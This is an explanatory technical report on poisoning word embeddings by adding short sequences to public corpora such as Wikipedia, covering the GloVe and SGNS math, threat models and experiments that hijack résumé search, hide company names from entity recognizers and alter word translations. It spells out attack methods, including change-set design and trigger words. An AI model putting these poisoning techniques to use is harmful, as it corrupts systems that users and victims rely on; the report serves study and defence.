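# Poisoning word embeddings with short sequences in public text: what the attacker must know and can change

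## Word embeddings, their training text and data poisoning

A word embedding is a list of numbers, called a vector, that represents a word. A training algorithm computes a vector for each word in its vocabulary from a large body of text, called the corpus, and gives similar vectors to words that people use in similar ways. A search engine can then use the vectors to return a page about couches to someone who typed "sofa", even if nobody listed the two words as synonyms.

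Word embeddings build on the distributional hypothesis, which linguists formulated in the 1950s after noticing that words with similar surroundings tend to have similar meanings. Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in *Speech and Language Processing*, illustrate it with the word "ongchoi". A reader who doesn't know the word, but sees it sautéed with garlic in one sentence and "superb over rice" in another, and remembers similar sentences about spinach and chard, will correctly guess that it is a leafy green. English speakers sometimes call it water spinach.

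Training good word vectors takes a lot of text, and much of it comes from sources such as Wikipedia and Twitter, which outsiders can edit or add to. This makes data poisoning possible, in which an attacker tampers with the training data so that the trained model misbehaves in a way the attacker has chosen. In *Humpty Dumpty*, Schuster, Schuster and colleagues (2020) applied data poisoning to word embeddings. They added sequences of at most 11 words to a copy of Wikipedia, trained embeddings on the result, and found that they could move one chosen word close to another chosen word.

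This report uses four terms from that work. The victim is whoever trains an embedding on the poisoned corpus. The source word is the word the attacker wants to move, and the target word is the one the attacker wants to move it towards. The change set is the set of sequences the attacker adds.

### From sentences to counts

Embedding algorithms learn from how often words occur near each other. Take three invented sentences: "bakers sell warm bread", "bakers sell warm rolls" and "garages sell old tyres". For each word, look up to two places to either side. A direct neighbour adds 1 to the count for that pair of words, and a word two places away adds ½. Four rows of the resulting table look like this (the columns left out hold only zeros for these rows):

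| | bakers | sell | warm | old | bread | rolls |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| bread | 0 | ½ | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| rolls | 0 | ½ | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| tyres | 0 | ½ | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| warm | 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

These numbers are cooccurrence counts, and each row is already a crude vector for its word. "Bread" and "rolls" have identical rows even though they never appear in the same sentence.

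The standard measure of how alike two vectors are is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between them:

cos(y, z) = (y · z) / (‖y‖ × ‖z‖)

Here y · z is the dot product, the sum of the products of the two vectors' matching entries, and ‖y‖ is the length of y, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. The cosine is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for opposite ones. The cosine of "bread" and "rolls" is 1. "Bread" and "tyres" share only "sell", so their dot product is 0.25. Both vectors have length √1.25, so their cosine is 0.25/1.25 = 0.2.

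A word's nearest-neighbour rank is its position when the whole vocabulary is sorted by cosine similarity to another word, with rank 1 the closest. Schuster and colleagues drew 100 random pairs of fairly common words, each with a source word and a target word. Before any attack, the median source word ranked about 192,000th by similarity to its target, roughly the middle of a 400,000-word vocabulary. After they had added at most 1,250 sequences per pair to the whole of Wikipedia, the median rank in a standard GloVe embedding was 2.

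Real tables of counts look like the toy one but are far larger. In Jurafsky and Martin's figures from a Wikipedia corpus, "cherry" occurs near "pie" 442 times and near "computer" twice, while "digital" occurs near "computer" 1,670 times and near "pie" 5 times. With one column for every word in the vocabulary, most cells are empty. Embedding algorithms compress these long rows into short vectors of perhaps 100 or 300 numbers, which are easier to store and tend to be more useful. The compression also makes it hard to see how a given change in the text will shift a given vector, which is the first problem an attacker has to solve.

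### What the algorithms fit

GloVe, short for Global Vectors, works directly on the table of co-occurrence counts. In *GloVe*, Pennington, Socher and Manning (2014) observed that ratios of counts carry meaning better than the counts themselves. In their corpus of 6 billion tokens (words and punctuation marks), "solid" is 8.9 times as likely to appear near "ice" as near "steam", and "gas" is less than a tenth as likely. For "water" and "fashion", which don't distinguish ice from steam, the ratio is close to 1. The logarithm of a ratio is a difference of logarithms, so they had the algorithm fit logarithms of counts so that differences between vectors could express these ratios.

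GloVe gives every word u two vectors, a word vector w(u) and a context vector c(u), and two single numbers, b(u) and b′(u), that absorb how common the word is. Write C(u,v) for the cooccurrence count of u and v. Training looks for the values that make this sum, taken over all pairs of words, as small as possible:

Σ f(C(u,v)) × [w(u) · c(v) + b(u) + b′(v) − log C(u,v)]²

GloVe aims to make the dot product of one word's word vector and the other's context vector close to the logarithm of their cooccurrence count, after adjusting for how common both words are. The weighting function f sets how much each pair matters. It equals (x/100)^¾ for counts x below 100 and 1 from there on, so a count of 1 gets a weight of about 0.03, a count of 10 gets about 0.18, and pairs that never cooccur are ignored. Pennington and colleagues gave rare cooccurrences less weight because they are noisy. Because GloVe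 fits the logarithm of the count, going from 1 cooccurrence to 10 shifts the value it fits by as much as going from 1,000 to 10,000. A handful of extra sentences can therefore change that value a lot for a rare pair of words and hardly at all for a common one. After training, GloVe adds the two vectors of each word u to get its embedding, e(u) = w(u) + c(u).

Skip-gram with negative sampling (SGNS), part of the 2013 word2vec family, runs through the text and trains the vectors on a guessing task, without building a co-occurrence table. Singh (2024) explains the steps in *Natural Language Processing*, a set of university lecture slides. Two words that occur near each other in the text form a positive example, and negative examples use words from elsewhere. The model estimates the probability that u and v form a true pair as 1/(1 + e^(−w(u)·c(v))), and training raises this estimate for positive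 examples and lowers it for negative ones.

The result is closer to GloVe than the procedure would suggest. Omer Levy and Yoav Goldberg showed, as Schuster and colleagues report, that with no limit on the length of the vectors the best solution again ties dot products to counts:

w(u) · c(v) = log [C(u,v) × Z / (C(u) × C(v))] − log k

C(u) is the total of u's row, Z is the total of the whole table, and k is the number of negative examples per positive one. Schuster and colleagues use a version that replaces negative values with 0. The first logarithm is the pointwise mutual information (PMI) of the two words, which measures how much more often they occur together than they would if words were placed at random. In the toy corpus, "bread" and "warm" occur together 3.2 times as often as expected by chance. For "bread" and "sell" the ratio is only 1.07, because "sell" occurs next to everything.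 After training, SGNS discards the context vectors and keeps only w(u).

The third algorithm in the 2020 experiments, CBHS (continuous bag of words with hierarchical softmax), is a word2vec variant that predicts a word from the words around it. It makes each prediction through a series of two-way choices down a tree that holds the vocabulary.

### Settings the victim chooses

Each algorithm has hyperparameters, settings that the victim fixes before training.

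| Hyperparameter | What it sets |
|---|---|
| Window size | How many places to either side of a word still count as near it |
| Vector dimension | How many numbers each vector has |
| Minimum word count | How often a word must occur in the corpus to get a vector at all |
| Maximum vocabulary size | How many words get vectors; beyond the limit, the rarest drop out |
| Count cutoff (GloVe only) | The count at which the weighting function stops rising, 100 in the formula above |
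| Negative samples (SGNS only) | The number k of negative examples for each positive one |
| Epochs | How many times training goes through the data |

GloVe and word2vec both give less weight to more distant words within the window, but they use different rules. GloVe counts a word d places away as 1/d. Word2vec samples word pairs at random, with a probability that falls linearly with distance. With a window of 5, a word three places away therefore counts as ⅓ in GloVe and as 0.6, on average, in word2vec.

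These choices change what the vectors capture. Pennington and colleagues found that small windows did better on grammar questions, that larger windows captured more meaning, and that making vectors longer than about 200 numbers brought diminishing returns. The minimum word count matters for poisoning because an attacker who wants to give a meaning to an invented word, such as a user name, must first get it into the corpus often enough for it to receive a vector.

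### First-order and second-order proximity

Two words can end up close together in an embedding because they appear together, as "polar" and "bear" do. This is first-order proximity. They can also end up close because they appear near the same other words, whether or not they appear near each other, as "bread" and "rolls" do in the toy corpus. This is second-order proximity, the kind that the distributional hypothesis is about.

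Schuster and colleagues give an example of two words that have similar vectors but seldom appear together, so co-occurrence alone would not predict their similarity. In a 100-dimensional GloVe model trained on Wikipedia, "terrible" is among the three nearest neighbours of "horrible", with a cosine similarity of 0.8. When the vocabulary is ranked by PMI with "horrible", however, "terrible" comes 3,675th. People usually choose one word or the other, since the second would add nothing and the two sound alike.

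The algorithms mix the two kinds differently. Because GloVe adds word and context vectors together, the dot product of two finished embeddings splits into two parts:

e(u) · e(v) = [w(u) · c(v) + c(u) · w(v)] + [w(u) · w(v) + c(u) · c(v)]

The first bracket holds the products that GloVe fitted to the counts, so it reflects how often the two words appear together. The second bracket compares word vectors with word vectors and context vectors with context vectors. Levy, Goldberg and Ido Dagan conjectured that it reflects how much the two words appear near the same other words, known as second-order proximity. No exact formula links the second bracket to the counts without doubtful assumptions, though Schuster and colleagues consider the evidence for the conjecture ample. SGNS keeps only the word vectors, which leaves w(u) · w(v), so second-order proximity matters more there. An attacker can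 therefore add text that puts the source word next to the target, or text that surrounds the source word with words that usually appear near the target.

### Other attacks with similar names

In corpus poisoning of word embeddings, the attacker never handles the model and can only add text, then wait for the victim to train on it. *Be Careful about Poisoned Word Embeddings* (Yang, Li et al., 2021) describes a different attack, in which the attacker already has a trained model and overwrites the vector of one rare word without changing the training text. "Corpus poisoning" also has a second meaning in research on search engines. *Reproducing HotFlip for Corpus Poisoning Attacks in Dense Retrieval* (Li, Eustratiadis and Kanoulas, 2025) uses it for planting passages in a document collection so that an unaltered search model returns them to users.

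### Fixed word vectors in 2025 and 2026

The embeddings discussed here assign one fixed vector to each word. Newer models such as BERT compute a new vector each time a word occurs, so "mouse" gets different vectors when it means the animal and when it means the computer device. Schuster and colleagues used fixed vectors because they are quicker to train and easier to store, and because many language-processing systems were built around them. The last reason has presumably weakened in the six years since.

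People still train fixed word vectors. Carlson, Bauer and Manning (2025), in *A New Pair of GloVes*, released two new sets of English GloVe vectors from Stanford to update the widely used 2014 ones, which have no entry for "covid". They think fixed vectors are still useful in settings with few resources, in models that must run with little compute, and in work where interpretability matters. *Gen AI for Sociology*, a set of course notes, teaches word2vec to social scientists as a way of analysing text. These sources don't measure how many products in service load such vectors.

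The Stanford release also shows why someone would retrain word vectors. Carlson and colleagues tested the old and new vectors in a program that finds names of people, places and organisations in text. On CoNLL-03, a standard test set released in 2003, the two did about equally well. On 2023 stories from outside the United States, the new 50-dimensional vectors scored 84.6 and the old ones 82.1 on F1, an accuracy measure with a maximum of 100. With 300 dimensions, the gap shrank to 0.4. The gain is modest, and getting it requires collecting newer text.

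The training text for one of the two sets came largely from web crawls and Reddit, with Reddit alone supplying 69 billion of some 220 billion tokens. The other set was trained on Wikipedia and Gigaword, an archive of newswire from 1994 to 2010. Gigaword makes up about 74 per cent of that corpus, and outsiders cannot add to it now. The rest is a Wikipedia dump of 20 July 2024, which includes any text from outsiders that nobody had removed by then.

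## The attacker's goals, permitted changes and knowledge of downstream systems

In Schuster and colleagues' main experiments, the attacker can only add short word sequences to the corpus. The attacker does not control training or the downstream system, meaning the search engine, translator or other program that loads the vectors.

The attacker is assumed to know a lot about how the victim trains the embeddings. The attack assumes that the victim will use one of a few large public corpora, because only those hold enough text to represent a language well, and that the task narrows the choice further. Wikipedia suits word-by-word translation because words appear in similar contexts across its language editions, while Twitter suits programs that process tweets. The attack also assumes that the algorithm and its hyperparameters are usually public, though separate tests cover attackers who have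 only a sample of the corpus or who plan for the wrong algorithm.

The limit of 11 words per sequence leaves room for the source word in the middle and five words on each side. Some sequences contain only the source word and the target word. In the experiments, the researchers put each sequence on its own line of the training file, as if it were a very short article or a tweet, and shuffled the lines.

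### Two goals

An attacker with a proximity goal wants to move the source word s towards one set of words, P, and away from another, N. Schuster and colleagues call these the positive and negative words. Within a fixed size limit, the attacker looks for the change set that makes this score as large as possible:

J = [Σ cos(e(s), e(t)) over t in P − Σ cos(e(s), e(t)) over t in N] / (|P| + |N|)

Here e(s) and e(t) are the vectors learned from the poisoned corpus, and |P| and |N| are the numbers of words in P and N. Suppose a company's name has cosines of 0.2 and 0.1 with two place names in P, and 0.6 and 0.5 with two other companies in N. Its score is (0.3 − 1.1)/4 = −0.2. If an attack raises both place-name cosines to 0.5 and lowers both company cosines to 0.3, the score rises to (1.0 − 0.6)/4 = 0.1. The test on 100 random word pairs used this goal with one positive word, no negative words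 and a limit of 1,250.

A rank goal fixes the result and keeps the cost down. The attacker wants s to become one of the r nearest neighbours of a target word t, with the smallest possible change set Δ:

minimise |Δ| subject to cos(e(s), e(t)) ≥ cos(e(t), e(n))

The word n is the target's r-th nearest neighbour, and |Δ| is the size of the change set. With r = 1, the source word must be at least as close to the target as the target's nearest neighbour. This goal suits an attack on a search engine that looks up the few nearest neighbours of each search term. A proximity goal is better suited to attacking a program that sorts words by the region of the embedding they fall in.

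The attacker must choose the change set before the victim trains, so it relies on a cosine predicted from cooccurrence counts. The prediction is sometimes wrong, and neighbour ranks also shift from one training run to the next. Schuster and colleagues therefore have the rank attacker add a safety margin by aiming for slightly more closeness than the prediction requires. A larger margin takes more sequences but makes the attack fail less often.

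### The size of a change set

The size of a change set is the number of sequences it contains or the number of times its most frequent word occurs in it, whichever is larger. For example, a change set might contain the sequences "zorvex bread", "zorvex bread" and "warm fresh zorvex rolls warm", where "zorvex" is an invented word. Its size is 3, because it has three sequences and its most frequent word, "zorvex", occurs three times. If the last sequence were "warm warm zorvex warm warm", the word "warm" would occur four times and the size would be 4.

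In the published attacks with additions only, the source word occurs once in every sequence and no other word occurs more often. The size of the change set therefore equals both the number of sequences and the number of new occurrences of the source word. With at most 11 words per sequence, a change set of size 1,250 adds at most 1,250 × 11 = 13,750 words.

Schuster and colleagues compared such numbers with word frequencies in a corpus of about 45 million English tweets. A word that occurs 250 times there ranks around 50,000th, near "frnds", and one that occurs 2,500 times would rank around 10,000th, near "incase". An invented word can therefore gain a vector and a meaning while staying about as rare as a common misspelling.

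### Adding and deleting

Anyone who can edit Wikipedia can also remove other people's text. To test whether this helps an attacker, Schuster and colleagues let the attacker replace words near the source word with random ones, and penalized replacements more heavily the closer they were to it. They tried three word pairs from the slogans in Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four* on GloVe embeddings trained on Wikipedia, with a size limit of 1,000.

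| Source and target | Predicted closeness, additions only | Predicted closeness, additions and deletions |
|---|---|---|
| war, peace | 0.2195 | 0.2195 |
| freedom, slavery | 0.2536 | 0.2536 |
| ignorance, strength | 0.2670 | 0.2641 |

The paper reports that deletions gave a slight advantage, but its figures don't show one. An attacker with more options can't do worse if they choose perfectly, so the lower number in the last row presumably comes from the search procedure, which picks one change at a time. The figures are also predicted from counts, not measured on a retrained embedding. Three pairs are too few to rule out that deletions help in some cases. They can't help with a made-up source word, though, because this attacker only deletes text around the source word, and a made-up word doesn't yet appear in any text.

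### General accounts of what attackers know and can do

Security researchers use general schemes to describe attackers of machine-learning systems. *When Does Machine Learning FAIL?* (Suciu, Mărginean and colleagues, 2018) describes an attacker along four dimensions whose initials spell FAIL. Features are the measured attributes of an item that the attacker can read, algorithm is the learning method available to the attacker, instances are the training examples available to the attacker, and leverage covers the features the attacker can change. *Wild Patterns* (Biggio and Roli, 2017) describes the attacker by goal, knowledge and capability. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) adds the stage of learning at which the attack happens and lists six capabilities.

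| Scheme | Dimension | In the poisoning of word embeddings |
|---|---|---|
| Suciu and colleagues | Features | Cooccurrence counts, which anyone with the corpus and the window size can compute |
| | Algorithm | GloVe, SGNS or CBHS, with its hyperparameters |
| | Instances | The text of the corpus, or a sample of it |
| | Leverage | The source word's counts, which additions can raise but not lower |
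| Biggio and Roli | Goal | Integrity: one chosen word goes wrong in a chosen way while the rest keeps working |
| | Knowledge | Training data, features and algorithm, but not the victim's vectors, which don't exist yet |
| | Capability | Influence on training data, limited to sequences of at most 11 words |
| NIST | Stage | Training |
| | Goal | Integrity |
| | Capabilities | Control of some training data, and sometimes of data the finished system reads |
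| | Knowledge | Full for the embedding in the downstream experiments, much less for the downstream system |

These schemes fit word embeddings imperfectly in places because they mostly concern classifiers, programs that learn from labelled examples to sort items into classes. Biggio and Roli note that their framework covers only this kind of learning. An embedding algorithm learns from unlabelled text, so NIST's "label limit", a restriction on the attacker's control over the labels of training examples, does not apply. The distinction between features and instances also nearly disappears. Suciu and colleagues point out that makers of malware detectors often keep some features secret, such as a program's reputation score, but a victim who runs public code on public text has much less to keep secret.

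Suciu and colleagues' concept of leverage applies well here. It includes the side effects of an attacker's changes, and they give the example of someone who posts tweets to shift word frequencies and so also changes the number of tweets. Similarly, a sequence that puts ten words around "zorvex" also makes those ten words neighbours of one another. Schuster and colleagues checked for side effects on word counts in one of their benchmark tests. For 99 per cent of the added words other than source and target, the total count changed by less than 1 per cent, so they treat the effect on other words as negligible.

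NIST calls an attack white-box if the attacker has full knowledge of the system, including its training data and hyperparameters, black-box if the attacker knows little or nothing, and gray-box if the attacker's knowledge is in between. These labels fit poorly here, mainly because the victim uses two trained models in sequence, the embedding and the program that loads it. In the downstream experiments, the attacker has almost white-box knowledge of the embedding but knows much less about the program, so no single label describes the attacker's knowledge of both.

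### Résumé search

The first downstream experiment attacked a search engine for job applications. Such engines often expand a query by adding each word's K nearest neighbours in an embedding, so that a search for one term also finds documents with related terms. They also give more weight to rare words. If a made-up word becomes the nearest neighbour of "iOS", a recruiter who searches for "iOS" also unknowingly searches for the made-up word, and a résumé containing that word gets a large boost in the ranking. An applicant could pass the word off as a Twitter or Skype handle.

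Schuster and colleagues collected about 2,000 résumés and 700 job titles from a mailing list for cybersecurity professionals, using the titles as queries. They started from the 20 most frequent query words, leaving out generic ones such as "software", and dropped two that had no vector. The remaining 18 targets included "iOS", "Python", "devops" and "analyst". For each target, they took 20 résumés containing that word, added a different made-up string to each, and put the altered copies into the search index alongside the originals. The attacker had a rank goal with r = 1, and the victim trained on all of Wikipedia plus the attacker's sequences.

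This table gives the share of targets for which the attack worked, with the average size of the change set in brackets:

| Where the made-up word ended up | GloVe, safety margin 0.1 | GloVe, safety margin 0.2 | SGNS, safety margin 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbour | 61.1% (211) | 94.4% (661) | 38.9% (215) |
| Among the nearest 3 | 94.4% (341) | 100% (649) | 55.6% (278) |
| Among the nearest 5 | 94.4% (341) | 100% (649) | 61.1% (287) |

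The averages cover successful cases only, which makes 211 look cheaper than it was. With the smaller margin, 11 of the 18 made-up words became nearest neighbours, and six more came second or third. From the two averages, those six had change sets of about 580 sequences each, so they missed first place despite costing far more. Doubling the margin brought 17 of the 18 to first place, for about three times the average number of additions. Against SGNS the same margin worked for only seven. (The paper's summary of its settings lists margins of 0.2 and 0.3 for this experiment, while the results give 0.1 and 0.2.)

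Successful changes to the embedding also changed the search results. When the query was the target word alone and the engine added one neighbour per word, the median rank of the attacker's résumé went from 88 to 1. With full job titles as queries, it went from 103 to 6. The effect was weaker when the engine added five neighbours per word, with the median for full job titles going from 111 to 14. All the altered résumés already contained the target word, so the experiment shows that poisoning can promote a résumé that already matches the query, but doesn't test whether it can promote one unrelated to the job.

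More simply, an attacker could leave Wikipedia alone and add the target's existing nearest neighbour to the résumé, such as "Android" for "iOS". Schuster and colleagues tried this with one résumé per target. Poisoning produced ranks about 2.5 times better on average, and it didn't require the attacker to claim any experience with Android.

### Company names in tweets

The second experiment concerned named-entity recognition, in which a program finds names in text and sorts them into types such as person, place or company. The victim trained GloVe on the 45 million tweets and used the resulting word vectors in two recognition programs. One used only these vectors, while the other also used each word's letters and a second set of vectors that change with the sentence. Both programs learned from WNUT 2017, a public set of labelled social media posts designed to test recognition of newly emerging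 names.

To hide a company, the attacker had a proximity goal. The positive words were the five most frequent one-word place names in the solver's training set, and the negative words were the five companies in that set whose vectors were closest to the target name's vector. The researchers did this for about 65 one-word company names that the training set didn't label as companies. They limited the number of new sequences according to how often the name already occurred in the tweets. For a name with 1,000 occurrences, the limit was 25 sequences in the weakest attack, 250 in the middle one and 500 in the strongest. They also capped the number for very common names.

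| Size limit | Full solver: read as company | Full solver: read as place | Vectors only: read as company | Vectors only: read as place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 12 | 4 | 5 | 4 |
| 1/40 of occurrences | 12 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| 1/4 of occurrences | 10 | 10 | 1 | 8 |
| 1/2 of occurrences | 6 | 19 | 1 | 22 |

Before any attack, the full solver recognised only 12 of the names as companies, so an attack had few to hide. The strongest attack cut this number to 6. It had a larger effect on the wrong answers, raising the number of names labelled as places from 4 to 19. The weakest attack didn't affect the full solver. The additional features gave that solver some protection but didn't stop the stronger attacks.

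The researchers also tried the opposite, making a new company easier to recognise. They invented the name "evilcorporation" and moved it towards five positive words, with no negative ones. These words are described as the five most frequent place names in the paper's text, but as the five most common companies in its table of parameters. The text is probably wrong, because only companies fit the aim and the results also suggest that companies were used.

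The full solver also uses a word's letters, and those in "evilcorporation" would suggest a company. To isolate the effect of the vector, the researchers assigned the one the attack had produced for "evilcorporation" to the real company names in the test, and compared the results with those from giving the same names the vector for unknown words. The full solver recognised 7 names with the unknown-word vector, 13 with a vector from at most 250 sequences and 25 with one from at most 2,500. The solver that used only vectors recognised 0, 8 and 18. This method did not test the invented name itself. The solvers' overall accuracy hardly changed, so a victim who monitored only that figure would have missed the attack.

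### Translation into three languages

A program can translate single words by aligning an English embedding with a Spanish one. It uses a few thousand known word pairs to find the rotation that best maps the English vectors onto the Spanish ones, then translates any other English word as the Spanish word nearest to its rotated vector. To make an invented English word translate as "gato", an attacker only has to move it next to "cat" in the English embedding and doesn't need to change the Spanish text.

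Schuster and colleagues tested an attack on word translation with 50 English target words, a made-up source word for each, and a rank goal with r = 1 and a margin of 0.1. The victim trained 300-dimensional GloVe vectors on Wikipedia and aligned them with existing Spanish, German and Italian embeddings, using 5,000 known word pairs per language. They considered only targets that the program translated correctly, and counted an attack as successful if the made-up word received the target's translation.

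| Language | Correct translations, first choice | Successful attacks, first choice | Correct translations, first 10 | Successful attacks, first 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 82% | 72% | 94% | 85% |
| German | 76% | 51% | 92% | 64% |
| Italian | 69% | 58% | 82% | 78% |

Each attack column gives a share of the correct translations in the column before it. A single set of additions to English text affected all three languages, though unevenly. Schuster and colleagues expect better translation programs to be easier to attack because they follow the English vector more closely. The Spanish results fit this expectation, with the highest figures for both ordinary translation and attack success, but the German program translated better than the Italian one and the attack on it succeeded less often.

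### What the attacker knew about the downstream systems

Schuster and colleagues claim that the attacker "need not know the details of downstream models". Suciu and colleagues asked two questions about earlier attack papers that are useful here: whether the paper stated a limit on the attacker's knowledge, and whether its experiments held the attacker to that limit.

In the translation attack, the attacker picked an English word and needed to know only that the program uses word vectors to translate. The same added text worked in three languages and did not depend on the word pairs used to align the languages' vectors by rotation.

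The attack on résumé search depends on the engine expanding queries with a retrained embedding and on recruiters searching for the target word. The attacker didn't need to know the engine's scoring formula or the other résumés. The researchers took their targets from the actual queries, but a real applicant would have to guess them, which isn't hard for "iOS" and may be harder for other targets such as "fwd" or "DDL". The applicant also had to put the made-up string into a document that the engine would read, so the attack resembles what NIST calls backdoor poisoning, in which the attacker plants a trigger during training and later shows it to the finished system.

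The named-entity experiment supports the claim least. To hide a company, the attacker took place names and the names of rival companies from the solver's training data. This is easy with WNUT 2017, which anyone can download, but a company that labels its own tweets would not normally publish them. An attacker could probably guess suitable words, since the most frequent place names in English tweets are well known, but Schuster and colleagues didn't test the attack with guessed words. They did show that one poisoned embedding could mislead two solvers with different inputs, but both solvers had learned from the same labelled data, so the test varied only their design.

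Biggio and Roli point out that even in attacks that supposedly require no knowledge, an attacker who knows what a system is for also knows roughly what data it learned from and which kinds of features it uses. All three attackers here had that sort of knowledge, so they probably didn't need to know most details of the downstream program.

In the experiments on a search engine, a named-entity recognizer and a translator, the attacker computed the changes from the corpus the victim would use and matched the method to the victim's embedding algorithm. Schuster and colleagues also tested attackers who had only part of the corpus or used an algorithm different from the victim's, but they measured only how far words moved in the embedding. They did not test an attacker with incomplete knowledge of both the embedding and the downstream system.

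## Predicting a word's new position from word counts

To test a change to the corpus directly, an attacker would have to train an embedding on the changed text and see where the word ended up. Schuster and colleagues needed about four hours on 12 processor cores to count the cooccurrences in Wikipedia and train a single embedding, so testing thousands of possible changes this way would take far too long. They instead used a formula, which they call a distributional expression, to predict from cooccurrence counts how close two words will be after training. The attacker trains one embedding beforehand and then compares possible changes using only arithmetic.

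### From the goal to the added text

Knowing the corpus helps the attacker mainly because the formula needs its counts. The whole attack runs through five steps:

| Step | What happens | What the attacker needs |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | The attacker picks the source word, the words to move it towards or away from, and a size limit or neighbour rank | Some idea of how the downstream system uses word vectors |
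| Formula | The attacker replaces each cosine in the goal with a prediction from counts | The embedding algorithm, its window size and its weighting by distance; the cooccurrence counts, or an estimate of them from similar text; sometimes a trained embedding |
| Count changes | A search finds which of the source word's counts to raise, and by how much | The same counts and formula |
| Text | A program writes sequences that produce roughly those counts | The window size and the weighting by distance |
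| Retraining | The victim trains on the corpus with the added sequences | Nothing, but the attacker has no control over this step |

The prediction only has to go up when the cosine in the trained embedding would go up, even if the two values differ. The change with the best prediction is then also a good change in practice. Schuster and colleagues assume that the two values rise together.

For a rank goal, the attacker must also know how high the prediction has to be for the source word to overtake the target's existing neighbours. Ranks in a trained embedding are unreliable because they shift between training runs, and very rare words sometimes appear beside words they have little to do with. Ranking the whole vocabulary by the formula would avoid this but takes too much computation. Schuster and colleagues therefore take the words around the desired rank in a trained embedding, compute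 the formula for each, and aim for the highest value plus the safety margin.

GloVe suits this approach because the text affects its vectors only through the counts. *Understanding the Origins of Bias in Word Embeddings* (2018) explains that GloVe fits its vectors to a finished table of counts. With word2vec, the order of the lines also matters somewhat. Schuster and colleagues found their attack on word2vec much more effective when the added sequences came at the end of the file. They shuffled the lines, so their results don't depend on this advantage.

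### The SPPMI and BIAS matrices

The formula starts from a table M with a row and a column for every word. Each cell holds the cooccurrence count of two words, adjusted for how common the words are. The adjustment differs between SGNS and GloVe.

For SGNS, the table is the shifted positive PMI matrix, or SPPMI:

SPPMI(u,v) = max(PMI(u,v) − log k, 0)

Levy and Goldberg (2014), in *Neural Word Embedding as Implicit Matrix Factorization*, proposed this matrix after working out what SGNS fits. For a single pair of words, they derived the value of the dot product x = w(u) · c(v) that is best for training. Each of the pair's C(u,v) true occurrences pushes x up, and each of its about k × C(u) × C(v)/Z negative examples pushes x down. The two effects balance when eˣ equals the number of true occurrences divided by the number of negative examples. Taking logarithms gives x = PMI(u,v) − log k.

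Pairs that never cooccur have a PMI of log 0, or minus infinity. Levy and Goldberg considered setting only those cells to 0, but then a pair seen less often than chance predicts would have a negative value and rank below a pair never seen at all. Setting every negative value to 0 removes this inconsistency and leaves most of the table at 0, which makes it practical to store.

The derivation assumes that every dot product can reach its best value independently of the others, which requires very long vectors. Levy and Goldberg trained SGNS on English Wikipedia with k = 5 and measured how far the result fell short of the best possible value of the training objective. Vectors of 100 numbers fell short by 39.3 per cent, vectors of 1,000 numbers by 7.1 per cent, and the SPPMI values by only 0.00004 per cent. The SGNS model that Schuster and colleagues attacked also used vectors of 100 numbers and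 k = 5, so SPPMI describes the optimum of that model's training objective much better than it describes the trained vectors.

For GloVe, the table is called BIAS, after the bias terms b(u) and b′(v) that GloVe learns for each word:

BIAS(u,v) = max(log C(u,v) − b(u) − b′(v), 0)

BIAS is the value that GloVe tries to give the dot product w(u) · c(v), with negative values set to 0. The attacker can't get the bias terms directly from the corpus and has to take them from a trained GloVe embedding. *Correspondence Analysis and PMI-Based Word Embeddings* (2024) reports earlier findings that the bias terms correlate highly with log C(u) and log C(v), which makes BIAS resemble PMI shifted by a constant. The constant matters because, if the bias terms equalled those logarithms exactly, BIAS would be the logarithm of C(u,v)/(C(u) × C(v)) before negative values are set to 0. That fraction practically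 never exceeds 1, so practically every entry in the table would be 0.

Newer theory relates the vectors to counts more closely. *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (2026) gives exact expressions for learned word vectors, built from the eigenvectors of a normalised table of counts. An eigenvector of a table is a direction that multiplication by the table stretches without turning. *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* (2026) defines each cell of that table by a formula that simplifies to 2(r − 1)/(r + 1), where r is the number of times two words occur together divided by the number expected by chance. For "bread" and "warm" in the toy corpus, r is 3.2 and the cell is 1.05, close to the PMI of 1.16. For a pair that never occurs together, the cell is −2, whereas the PMI is minus infinity. However, finding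 the eigenvectors generally takes a large numerical computation, and an attacker who used them directly would have to update them for each change they considered. Both papers use the result to explain the geometry of embeddings, where the amount of computation matters less.

### Three predictions for one pair of words

The first-order expression predicts closeness from how often two words occur together:

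sim₁(u,v) = M(u,v) / N(u,v)

N(u,v) keeps the result between 0 and 1. To get it, compute the cell M(u,v) as if the cooccurrence count were C(u), the total of u's row, and again as if it were C(v). Multiply the two values and take the square root. For SPPMI this comes to

N(u,v) = √( log[Z/(k × C(u))] × log[Z/(k × C(v))] )

The second-order expression compares the words' entire rows in the table, M(u) and M(v), and the combined expression is the average of both:

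sim₂(u,v) = cos(M(u), M(v))

sim₁₊₂(u,v) = ½ sim₁(u,v) + ½ sim₂(u,v)

Suppose the invented word "zorvex" already occurs in a small corpus with Z = 1,048,576, and k = 1. The logarithms are to base 2, which gives round numbers, and the base cancels out of all three expressions.

| Word | Total count | Count with "zorvex" | SPPMI with "zorvex" | Count with "bread" | SPPMI with "bread" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
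| zorvex | 16 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 6 |
| bread | 2,048 | 2 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| warm | 8,192 | 8 | 6 | 128 | 3 |
| old | 8,192 | 1 | 3 | 16 | 0 |
| fresh | 8,192 | 0 | 0 | 1,024 | 6 |

All other words have an SPPMI of 0 with both. The cell for "zorvex" and "bread" is log₂[2 × 1,048,576/(16 × 2,048)] = log₂ 64 = 6, and the same formula gives the other cells.

For the first-order expression, log₂(1,048,576/16) = 16 and log₂(1,048,576/2,048) = 9, so N = √(16 × 9) = 12 and sim₁ = 6/12 = 0.5. For the second-order expression, only "warm" has a positive value in both rows, so the dot product is 6 × 3 = 18. The row for "zorvex" has length √(6² + 6² + 3²) = 9, and so does the row for "bread". This gives sim₂ = 18/81 ≈ 0.22. The combined prediction is (0.5 + 0.22)/2 ≈ 0.36.

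Suppose "zorvex" had occurred once near "fresh" and never near "old". The dot product would be 6 × 3 + 3 × 6 = 36, and sim₂ would double to 0.44, while sim₁ would stay at 0.5. The combined prediction would rise to 0.47, although "zorvex" and "bread" would still occur together only twice.

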